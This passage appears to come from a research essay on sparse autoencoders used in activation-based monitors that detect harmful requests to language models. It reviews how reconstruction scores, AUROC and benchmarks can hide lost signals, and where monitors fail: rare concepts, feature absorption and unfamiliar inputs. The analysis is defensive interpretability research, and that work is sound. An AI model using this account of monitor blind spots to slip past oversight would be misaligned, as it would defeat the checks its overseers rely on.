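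In another of the paper's examples, several receivers pick up the same signal, each with its own noise. The shared signal has the largest variance, so reverse water-filling gives it the first bits, and up to a certain rate a blind code does as well as an informed one. Above that rate, the blind code also records the noise, and each further bit adds less information about the signal.

Lost detail is therefore harmless when the target lies along the direction with the most variance, but harmful intent doesn't seem to lie there. Llorente-Saguer (2026) studied 12 small models in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. The direction that best separated the average harmful prompt from the average harmless one was on average 82 degrees from the direction in which harmless prompts varied most. The separating direction could still have a fair amount of variance,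 but a code that prioritizes directions by variance wouldn't keep it first.

One might hope to avoid choosing a label by preserving all possible linear probes equally well. Deshpande calculates which directions to keep in that case if the code can keep only a fixed number. Let σ² be the total squared size of the activations along a direction over *n* examples, and let λ be a penalty that keeps the probes' weights small. The costs of dropping the direction are

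$$\text{squared error: } \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{all probes equally: } \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\lambda}\right)^2$$

The second loss levels off at 1 for directions that are easy to read, but both losses rise with σ², so both rules drop the directions with the smallest σ² first. To keep one of these directions, the designer has to specify which labels matter.

This calculation leaves out sparsity, and sparse codes have more freedom in what they distort. In a two-dimensional example, Deshpande constructs two reconstructions with the same squared error and the same L0. One distorts only the first coordinate and the other only the second, so each preserves a probe that the other damages. Deshpande also found this freedom in GPT-2 Small by training three pairs of SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error and an L0 of about 31. One SAE in each pair had an added penalty for changing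 the predictions of linear probes. It distorted those predictions about 11% less on average, although the ordinary SAE was clearly better for 9–10% of randomly chosen targets. Lower error doesn't guarantee better probes either. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) presents an SAE that reconstructs activations better than the one it was fine-tuned from, but probes on all its features averaged 93.71% accuracy over eight tasks, compared with 93.69% for the original SAE.

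### What one lost signal does to the alarm

Suppose an activation contains two independent signals of harm. Both are normally distributed, with the same spread for harmful and harmless texts, and in each signal the averages of the two classes are 2 standard deviations apart. The best monitor adds the signals together, which separates the classes by 2√2, or about 2.83, standard deviations. If the SAE discards one signal, the separation falls to 2. For a separation of *d*,

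$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{recall at 1\% false positives} = \Phi(d-2.33),$$

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *t*.

| | Both signals | One signal |
|---|---|---|
| Separation in standard deviations | 2.83 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.977 | 0.921 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 69% | 37% |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 40% | 14% |

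With only one signal, the monitor's AUROC falls by less than 0.06, but at a 1% false-positive rate it misses 63% of harmful texts instead of 31%. For it to catch 69% of them again, its false-positive rate would have to rise to 6.7%, nearly seven times as many false alarms. If half of the texts are harmful, the information about the label falls from about 0.72 bits to 0.49.

These figures would be the same whether the lost signal accounted for half of the activation's variance or a thousandth of it, because they depend on the gap between the classes relative to the signal's own spread. The loss also depends on the signals being independent. If they were copies of each other, discarding one would not affect detection.

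AUROC changes so little because it is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A monitor that caught nothing at false-positive rates up to 1% and everything at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

The gap between AUROC and recall at 1% false positives can be even wider in real classifiers. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters that reads the text itself. Its AUROC was 0.939, for which the formulas above would give a recall of about 45%, but its actual recall was only 30%. The main cause was harmless prompts that look harmful. When the harmless texts were ordinary instructions, ShieldGemma caught between 80% and 95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source. When the harmless texts came from XSTest, a set written to resemble dangerous requests,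 it caught between 15% and 31%. A few such prompts with high scores raise the threshold needed to keep false positives at 1%, so more harmful prompts fall below it. The combined test set had only 750 harmless prompts, so the recall figure depends heavily on the seven or eight with the highest scores.

ShieldGemma doesn't use an SAE, so its low recall isn't a result of discarded features. But the same gap appears in Llorente-Saguer's dense probes. Two ways of fitting a probe gave average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975, but recalls of 80% and 71%. Another test took a probe direction from the base version of Google's Gemma-3 and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. Its AUROC was 0.922, almost the same as in the one-signal example, but it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 37% in that example. We can't work out recall from AUROC without knowing the shape of the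 score distributions, especially among the highest-scoring harmless texts.

### How a monitor can do better with less

The data-processing inequality limits the best possible classifier, but a monitor usually uses a linear probe, which may be far from the best. When Smith and colleagues reported that SAE-based probes did worse than dense ones, a forum reader objected that the comparison was unfair because features contain less information than the activation and are basically linear in it, so a probe on features can learn only a subset of what a dense probe can.

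The reader is right that features can't contain more information. But they aren't linear functions of the activation, because the encoder sets most of them to zero, and which ones it sets to zero depends on the input. Suppose that harmless texts have a value of 0 along some direction, while half of the harmful texts have a value of +3 and the other half −3. A linear score along this direction can only rise or fall steadily, so it ranks half of the harmful texts above the harmless ones and half below. Its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the SAE has a feature for each end:

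$$z_1 = \max(0,\,x-1), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\,-x-1)$$

The sum of the two features is 2 for every harmful text and 0 for every harmless one, so a linear probe on the features separates the two groups perfectly. But the features contain less information than *x*, because every value of *x* between −1 and 1 produces the same pair of zeros.

A probe on the reconstruction wouldn't help in this case. Along this direction, the decoder subtracts the second feature from the first, which puts the texts back in their original order.

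Two weaker versions of the reader's argument hold. Among texts that activate exactly the same features, each feature is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so a dense probe can match any linear probe on the features. And a classifier that can compute anything from the activation can always match one that reads features, because it can run the SAE itself. But we can't tell from either version whether a linear probe on the activation or one on the features will do better on texts in general. That depends on whether real dictionaries happen to transform the activation nonlinearly in ways that suit the monitor's task.

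Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition of information that takes the classifier's limits into account. Let 𝒱 be the set of predictors that an observer is able to use, such as all linear probes. The usable information about *Y* in *X* is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = \min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f(Y)\big] \;-\; \min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f(Y\mid X)\big]$$

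The first term is the average surprise at the true label for the best predictor that ignores *X*, and the second is the same average for the best predictor that uses *X*. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, the difference is ordinary mutual information.

With a restricted 𝒱, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in a cipher that unlimited computing power could break. Decrypting the messages adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes them useful to someone who can only read plain text. In the example with values of +3 and −3, suppose half the texts are harmful. The activation and the features then each contain one bit about the label, but a linear probe can use that bit only when it reads the features.

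Encoding loss is the difference in performance between two linear probes, so it is closer to a loss of usable information than to a loss of Shannon information. It can therefore be negative without contradicting the data-processing inequality.

### When labelled examples are scarce

The definition of usable information assumes that the observer has found the best predictor in 𝒱, but a designer has to find one from a limited number of labelled texts. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an estimate of usable information from *N* examples is likely to be from the true value. The limit is larger for more flexible sets of predictors and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so halving it takes four times as many examples. For linear regression, it depends on the lengths of the input and weight vectors rather than on their number of entries. A probe on half a million features, nearly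 all of them zero, may therefore need fewer examples than you would expect from its number of weights.

Kudo cites related results showing that the less a compressed code keeps about its input, the smaller the possible gap between performance on training data and on new data. An SAE's full code keeps so much that these results barely limit the gap, but reading only *k* features removes far more information.

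The two-signal example shows how much this can matter. Suppose both signals are in an activation with 4,000 entries, and all the other entries contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dense probe takes its weights from the difference between the average harmful activation and the average harmless one. With *n* training examples of each class and *m* entries, the errors in the weights reduce the separation to about

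$$\frac{d^2}{\sqrt{d^2 + 2m/n}}$$

The competing sparse probe reads 16 features, which include one of the signals but not the other.

| Training examples per class | AUROC of the dense probe (both signals) | AUROC of the sparse probe (one signal) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

With 100 examples per class, the probe with less information performs much better than the dense probe. The two perform equally well at about 1,000 examples per class, and after that only the dense probe improves.

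The example favors the sparse probe because it assumes that the designer already knew which 16 features to read. It also makes the dense probe's task harder because the noise is equally strong in every direction. Real activations appear to be easier for a dense probe. In Llorente-Saguer's small models, a probe built from the same difference of averages reached a mean AUROC of 0.975 with 100 examples per class, and using more than 50 per class barely improved it. A sparse probe could therefore gain little by needing fewer examples, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat ordinary methods even in difficult conditions.

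## Does a good reconstruction score show that little was lost?

Measuring what an SAE loses about harmful requests requires labelled examples, but the two scores usually reported for an SAE can be computed without them. One is the share of the activation's variance that the reconstruction explains, and the other is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that most new SAE designs have aimed to improve these scores at a given L0.

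### What the two scores average over

Variance explained is 1 minus the FVU. As in the three-component example, it can stay high even when the reconstruction completely omits a direction with little variance.

For the second score, researchers run the model on ordinary text, swap in the reconstruction at one layer and record the rise in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this for an SAE trained on GPT-2. The loss rose from 3.96 to 4.04, which means that the probability of the right token fell by about 8% on a typical token. Karvonen and colleagues rescale the result:

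$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here *H*<sub>orig</sub> is the model's normal loss, *H*\* is its loss with the reconstruction, and *H*<sub>0</sub> is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Replacing the activation with zeros can raise the loss so much that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. If it raised GPT-2's loss to 10, for instance, the SAE above would score 0.987.

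Prediction loss improves on variance explained because errors that don't change the model's output don't affect it. But, like perplexity, it is averaged over ordinary text. Suppose an SAE drops a concept present on one token in 1,000, adding 1 to the loss on each of those tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.001, about an eightieth of the rise that Delisle and Tan measured in GPT-2. The model may also hold information that has little effect on the next token. For example, a monitor needs to detect whether a user is planning an attack, even though this hardly changes which word should follow "the".

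### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on middle-layer activations from ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama-3.1 and two of Gemma-2. Each SAE keeps 64 active features from a dictionary four times as large as the activation. In each model, a single direction (the first principal component) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

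The cause is massive activations, huge values that early layers write into a few entries of the activation on a few tokens, often the first. Later tokens then attend to these tokens, largely regardless of what the text is about.

Let *w*<sub>1</sub> be the main direction's share of the variance. The FVU is then a weighted average of the FVU along that direction and the FVU everywhere else:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

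SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. For GPT-2, *w*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9685 and the FVU elsewhere is 0.1406, which gives

$$0.9685 \times 0 + 0.0315 \times 0.1406 \approx 0.0044$$

The SAE explains 99.6% of the variance overall but only 86% of the variance outside the main direction. The main direction's share of GPT-2's variance, *w*<sub>1</sub>, is 96.85%, so an SAE that copied this direction and discarded everything else would still explain that much. The overall figure understates the error outside the main direction by a factor of 1/(1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>), or about 32.

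In Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor is about 890. That model's SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the rest unexplained.

The main direction also distorts which features look important. Delisle and Tan set features to zero one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's loss rose. They then trained more SAEs from different random seeds and looked for matching features. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

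TopK training causes this because it allows many ways to rebuild a single direction. One feature can point straight along it, or two features can each point 60 degrees away from it, on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel when both are active. Both solutions have zero error, and training can reach either one, depending on its random start. If a researcher removes one feature of such a pair, the other's sideways part no longer cancels, so the model's predictions get worse and the removed feature looks important.

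The size penalty in older SAEs discourages slanted pairs because they need larger values than a single aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%. L0 and the unexplained variance outside the main direction both changed by less than 1%. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same reconstruction score even when most of the features a reviewer would examine first are different.

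### Removing the main direction

Delisle and Tan correct for this by subtracting the main direction from each activation and training the SAE on what remains, so the SAE uses no features to represent that direction. They add the original component back to the reconstruction before the model uses it.

| Model | Variance in the main direction | Unexplained overall | Unexplained elsewhere | Unexplained elsewhere after the correction |
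|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

Qwen's SAEs have the best overall reconstruction score of the five, and Gemma-2-9B's have the worst. Outside the main direction, Qwen's score worst and GPT-2's score best.

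The correction reduced the error elsewhere by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in every other model. It reduced the rise in prediction loss by 44% in Qwen and by 1% to 11% in the others. Part of the gain comes from freeing active features to represent other information. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features for directions partly aligned with the main one, which left almost none for the content of the text. The corrected SAE stores one extra number per token, but when Delisle and Tan removed one feature to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

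Important features also became far more reproducible. The share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen. A designer with an existing SAE can get a similar result without retraining by excluding from the ranking any features that point partly along the main direction.

The two Gemma-2 models needed little correction. Their most important features already recurred about 90% of the time, although the overall score still understated the error elsewhere by a factor of three to five. The problem also depends on the layer and on which tokens are included. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the main direction holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recur without any correction. Leaving out the first token reduces the main direction's share from about 97% to between 3% and 4% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7%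 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Many public SAEs avoid most of the distortion because their developers normalized the activations or skipped special tokens. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the main direction is typically 2% to 5% higher than the overall error, although it is 56% higher at one Gemma layer. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the overall error. Qwen Scope's developers removed extreme activations before training, and their SAEs reconstruct ordinary tokens about as well as the overall score suggests, but they can fail completely on the remaining 0.8% of tokens. At one layer, including those tokens raised the squared error above the total variance, so using the mean activation for every token would have been more accurate. A monitor that pools features over a whole text would include those tokens.

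### Did better reconstruction help classifiers?

Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected SAEs made better classifiers. They used four text-classification tasks: sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in Amazon reviews, the topic of news stories, and the emotion in short messages. For each of eight models, they trained logistic regressions on 1, 20 or 100 features, averaging each feature over the first 64 tokens. They chose the features whose activity gave the most information about the label. The dense probes used the full activation, averaged in the same way.

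The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over the four tasks. In each pair, the first figure is for the standard SAEs and the second for the corrected ones.

| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 / 56.6 | 75.1 / 74.8 | 79.0 / 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6 / 55.5 | 73.7 / 74.2 | 77.8 / 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 / 58.2 | 78.8 / 79.7 | 82.6 / 83.0 | 83.9 |
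| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7 / 59.1 | 79.0 / 79.3 | 83.0 / 83.4 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 / 58.8 | 79.4 / 79.3 | 83.3 / 82.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 / 60.0 | 78.9 / 79.3 | 82.0 / 82.9 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 / 58.5 | 80.5 / 80.8 | 83.9 / 84.3 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 / 60.8 | 79.8 / 80.1 | 83.9 / 83.9 | 86.4 |

The correction made almost no difference to accuracy. With a single feature, accuracy fell in five models and rose in three. With 20 or 100 features, it rose in six of the eight, but always by less than one percentage point. Even in Qwen, where reconstruction improved a lot and the unexplained variance outside the main direction fell by a third, accuracy with 20 features rose by only 0.4 points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.9). The clearest exception came when the classifiers read only the last token of the text. The correction then raised accuracy with 20 features by about 6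 points in Pythia-160M and 2 points in Qwen, but changed it by less than a point in the other six models.

The dense probes were more accurate than the feature-based ones in every model, by 5 to 7 points when the latter used 20 features from the standard SAEs and by 1 to 4 points when they used 100. Delisle and Tan didn't train probes on the reconstruction or on all features, so we can't divide these gaps exactly into encoding loss and selection loss. But going from 20 features to 100 closed between 42% and 79% of the gap without changing the SAE, so at least that much of the 20-feature gap was selection loss.

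Another of their tests measured how much information about the label is in the main direction, which accounts for most of the variance. Dense probes that read only this direction scored between 38% and 40%, when random guessing would score about 35%. Removing it changed the dense probes' accuracy by less than 0.2 points in every model. The main direction therefore contributed almost nothing to these four tasks.

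The same direction is essential to the model. When Delisle and Tan replaced the direction's value with its average, Qwen's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. An SAE must preserve this direction to score well on prediction loss, but preserving it gives a classifier of this kind almost no useful information.

### SAEs that reconstruct worse and classify better

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight measures. Better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries so that the small inner ones have to reconstruct the activation on their own, recovered less of the model's prediction loss than TopK SAEs. But at an L0 between 40 and 200, they did best at classifying text from a single feature and at keeping separate concepts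 in separate features. The oldest design had the worst prediction loss, but its versions with an L0 above 200 did best at single-feature classification. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* likewise found that newer designs improved both reconstruction scores but did not classify better in difficult conditions.

One reason for the mismatch is feature absorption. When one concept implies another, an SAE can use one fewer active feature by having the specific concept's feature represent both. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that activates on 95% of such words but not on the other 5%, where more specific features activate instead. Similarly, a "chemical weapon" feature might not activate on the word "sarin" because the SAE has a separate feature for sarin.

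Neither the reconstruction nor a probe that reads all features loses anything in this case, but a monitor that reads only the general feature would miss the request. Both reconstruction scores measure encoding, so a designer can't use them to judge selection loss. They can even be misleading. When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, prediction loss generally improved, while absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

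Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, made reconstruction worse and classification better with one change. Whitening rescales the activations before they enter the SAE so that every principal component has the same variance. The SAE then has no reason to favour the directions that were largest. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the average results were:

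| | Ordinary training | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Accuracy from one feature | 0.754 | 0.809 |

The SAEs' unrecovered prediction loss more than tripled, from 1% to 3.2%, yet single-feature accuracy rose by over 5 points. SAEs of the older design showed almost the same pattern.

A drop in variance explained can be misleading for the reason Delisle and Tan give. When they whitened Qwen's activations, the total error rose to 2.4 times its former value, while the error outside the main direction fell by 39%. In Gemma-2-2B, though, both errors rose slightly. Their own correction, which deals only with the main direction, did not consistently improve single-feature accuracy. Whitening may therefore help because it gives more weight to all the smaller directions, although the two studies used different tasks.

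Jeong and Kim showed that good reconstruction without the right features is possible in theory, and it also happens in trained SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of those features. On real activations, they compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.69 on classification from a few features, and the trained ones scored 0.72. Evidently, a nearly arbitrary set of features can preserve much of the information a classifier needs.

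Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied how features affect the model's behaviour. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features and recorded the effect on a behaviour such as choosing the grammatically correct verb. They then tried to predict the effect of removing each subset by adding up the effects of single features.

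For six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B, the FVU on a prompt barely correlated with how often these predictions got the direction of the effect wrong (rank correlations of −0.11 to −0.01 across three behaviours). The same errors correlated at 0.27 to 0.43 with the share of the variation in behaviour that adding up single effects can't explain, which measures how strongly the features interact. This is weak evidence about lost information, because Ma and colleagues left the error vector in place throughout, so the model could still use whatever the SAE had missed. The result does show that an SAE with a low FVU can be a poor guide to what its features do in combination.

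### The benchmarks are noisy too

Researchers can compare SAEs on tasks instead of by reconstruction score, but some task scores are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, varying only the random seed. Chanin used the spread of the results to calculate how large a gap between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, is unlikely to be due to chance.

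| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classification from 1 feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Classification from 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Classification from 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests delete features and observe the effect on classifiers. Spurious correlation removal checks whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on an accidental association, such as the one between gender and profession. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the features for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact.

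Chanin recommends against using either test. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data, a perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones.

This weakens some of the evidence above. Part of the Matryoshka SAEs' lead in SAEBench comes from these two tests, and the largest gains that Sarawatula and Klindt report for whitening also come from them, including a 372% improvement in targeted probe perturbation. Their gain of about 0.055 in single-feature accuracy is better supported. It exceeds the smallest reliable difference for a single pair of runs, and it is an average over many pairs of SAEs.

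Classification from a few features did better in Chanin's checks. On the artificial data, SAEs that recovered the true features more accurately also tended to classify better. But the test doesn't distinguish between SAEs when the tasks are too easy. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy, even though their scores for recovering the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

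Squared error separated SAEs more cleanly than any task score did, which may help explain why developers keep relying on it. When Chanin trained four close variants of one design, three times each, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those were reconstruction scores, and two were scores for classification from one or five features on the 113 datasets.

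## What is in the part the features leave out?

Reconstruction scores measure the size of the error vector, but what a monitor loses depends on what the error contains. The monitor loses little if the error is mostly noise, but if it contains whole concepts that the dictionary lacks, one of them may be the concept the monitor is supposed to detect. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error vector directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They were motivated partly by Gao and colleagues' finding that the squared error falls toward a floor above zero as dictionaries grow, so larger dictionaries alone may never remove all of it.

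### How much of the error a linear map can predict

Engels and colleagues used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from general text. Writing *e* for the error vector *x* − *x̂*, they fitted two linear regressions for each SAE:

$$a^{\top}x \approx \|e\|^2, \qquad Bx \approx e$$

The weights *a* predict the size of the error on a token from the activation, and the matrix *B* predicts the error vector. Both regressions also have a constant. On held-out activations, the first regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size, with the weakest results in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the number of active features, did much worse except in the earliest layers. The error vector was harder to predict. The second regression explained 15% to 72% of it, depending on the SAE,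 with lower values for wider dictionaries and higher L0.

The earlier example of an activation with three independent components shows how an error can be a linear function of the activation. The best code drops the smallest component, so the error along it is the component itself, and a regression predicts it perfectly. The code gives the largest component three bits, and the error along it is almost random. For this kind of code, the share of the error along a component that a regression can predict equals the share of the component's variance that the code loses.

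| Variance of the component | Error after coding | Share of the error that is linear in the activation |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

Across all three components, 44% of the squared error is predictable. A high percentage for a real SAE therefore suggests that the SAE barely covers some directions, which is how Engels and colleagues interpret their result.

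They split each error vector into linear error, the part *Bx* that the regression predicts, and nonlinear error, the remainder *n*. In the middle layers, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced only the linear error. The nonlinear error stayed about the same size, even on individual tokens. In other layers it shrank somewhat, though few SAEs were available to check. Raising L0 also reduced the nonlinear error. Large SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones, so a wider dictionary gives limited help on the tokens that a small one reconstructs worst.

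Engels and colleagues used the size regression to test whether the two parts really differ. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular concept directions, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, its squared length is the sum of the squared strengths of the concepts present. A weighted sum of the vector's entries can compute this exactly. The regression was almost perfect for whole activations. It was clearly more accurate for linear error than for nonlinear error, which suggests that more of the linear error consists of ordinary concept directions.

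They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The new SAEs left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the features from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. These gaps are modest, so each part probably mixes different kinds of error. The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction inside the model, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

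### What this means for a probe

A weighted sum of the entries of *Bx* is also a weighted sum of the entries of *x*. A dense probe can therefore use any linear signal in the linear error without knowing that the SAE exists. A probe on the reconstruction has a harder job, because the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = x - e = (I - B)\,x - n,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The factor *I* − *B* weakens some directions of the activation and may erase others, and *n* adds a disturbance that a dense probe doesn't face. If the SAE has only weakened the direction that indicates harm, the probe can give it a larger weight, but doing so also magnifies the disturbance. If the SAE has erased the direction, no weight will bring it back.

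So linear error isn't always lost information. If an SAE made every activation 10% shorter, its error would be perfectly predictable, but its features would have lost nothing. Engels and colleagues considered this possibility because the reconstructions they studied were about 10% shorter than the activations. If the regression were only undoing this shrinkage, the error it predicted would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation. The similarity was about 0.5, which rules out uniform shrinkage as the main cause. However, an SAE that shrinks some directions more than others could also produce a low cosine, and a probe could partly correct for that.

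A dense probe can't read everything in the activation either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two sparse concepts that share a single dimension. As the concepts become rarer, a simple nonlinear decoder can read both almost perfectly, but any linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained.

### What the error may consist of

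Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three ingredients:

$$e = \text{unlearned concepts} + \text{dense components} + \text{introduced error}$$

Unlearned concepts have a direction in the activation but no feature in the dictionary. Dense components are spread over too many directions for a few features to capture. They might be noise, or information that the model doesn't store along straight lines. Introduced error occurs when the SAE has learned a concept but gets its direction or strength slightly wrong.

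The researchers suspect that linear error is mostly unlearned concepts and dense components, and that nonlinear error is mostly introduced. They tested this on artificial activations. They treated an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known features, as the true activations, then deleted some features to imitate unlearned concepts and added noise to imitate dense components and introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added for it, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added for that. However, the method failed when they built the activations from random directions, so it depends on structure that real activations may only partly share.

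Engels and colleagues tested whether introduced error comes mainly from a poor encoder. They kept the dictionary and L0 fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best features and values. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. The cause may therefore be the learned directions or the limit on how many features can be active.

### Rare concepts go missing first

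Judging from the toy model of Mencattini and colleagues, an SAE might omit rare concepts because leaving them out adds the least reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, which could name every London borough, although their largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. They also checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Concepts that were common in the training data nearly always had a feature, while rare ones usually had none.

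The threshold depended on the number of live features, meaning those that ever became active in a large sample of text. With *N* live features, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when it made up slightly less than one token in *N*. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was around one token in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, as the name of an obscure toxin easily could, would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

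Korznikov and colleagues could check the pattern exactly, because they built their artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. The most common concept appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Nearly all the directions that their SAEs recovered belonged to the most common concepts. Of the four designs they tried, TopK did best, with 43% of the directions. When every concept was equally common, the same design recovered 99.9%, so uneven frequency was what defeated it. (The other three designs recovered almost nothing even then.)

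When a dictionary has no feature for a concept, its other features may still carry the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A dense probe on the reconstruction could combine such features. A monitor that reads only a few features could do this only if its designer had chosen both, so a gap in the dictionary may appear as selection loss rather than encoding loss.

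Frequency in the SAE's training data seems to matter, so one remedy is to change that data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma-2 models only on medical text. They used about 195,000 examples, mostly exam questions, totaling some 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than comparable general-purpose SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for taste sensations. The Gemma Scope features that the researchers list for the same kind of text include features for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

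The medical SAEs' errors were also less predictable from the activation, which fits the idea that specialized training fills in missing concepts. But their nonlinear error, as Engels and colleagues measure it, was larger than the general-purpose SAEs', even though their total error was smaller. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test whether any classifier improved. They do cite an earlier finding that comes closer to what a safety monitor needs: SAEs trained on general text lacked features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

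Specialized training helps only with subjects that the designer anticipates. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike a model's training data activate more features than familiar inputs do, and often have larger reconstruction errors. A monitor may therefore lose the most on unfamiliar inputs, including attacks designed to be unlike anything the developers have seen. A TopK SAE can't activate more features for these inputs, because its L0 is fixed.

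### A classifier that reads only the error

The most direct test of whether the discarded part contains information about harm is to train a classifier on it. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did this in a side experiment during their work on detecting bioweapons requests, training a logistic regression on the error vector at the last token. It performed about as well as classifiers trained on the features or on the full activation.

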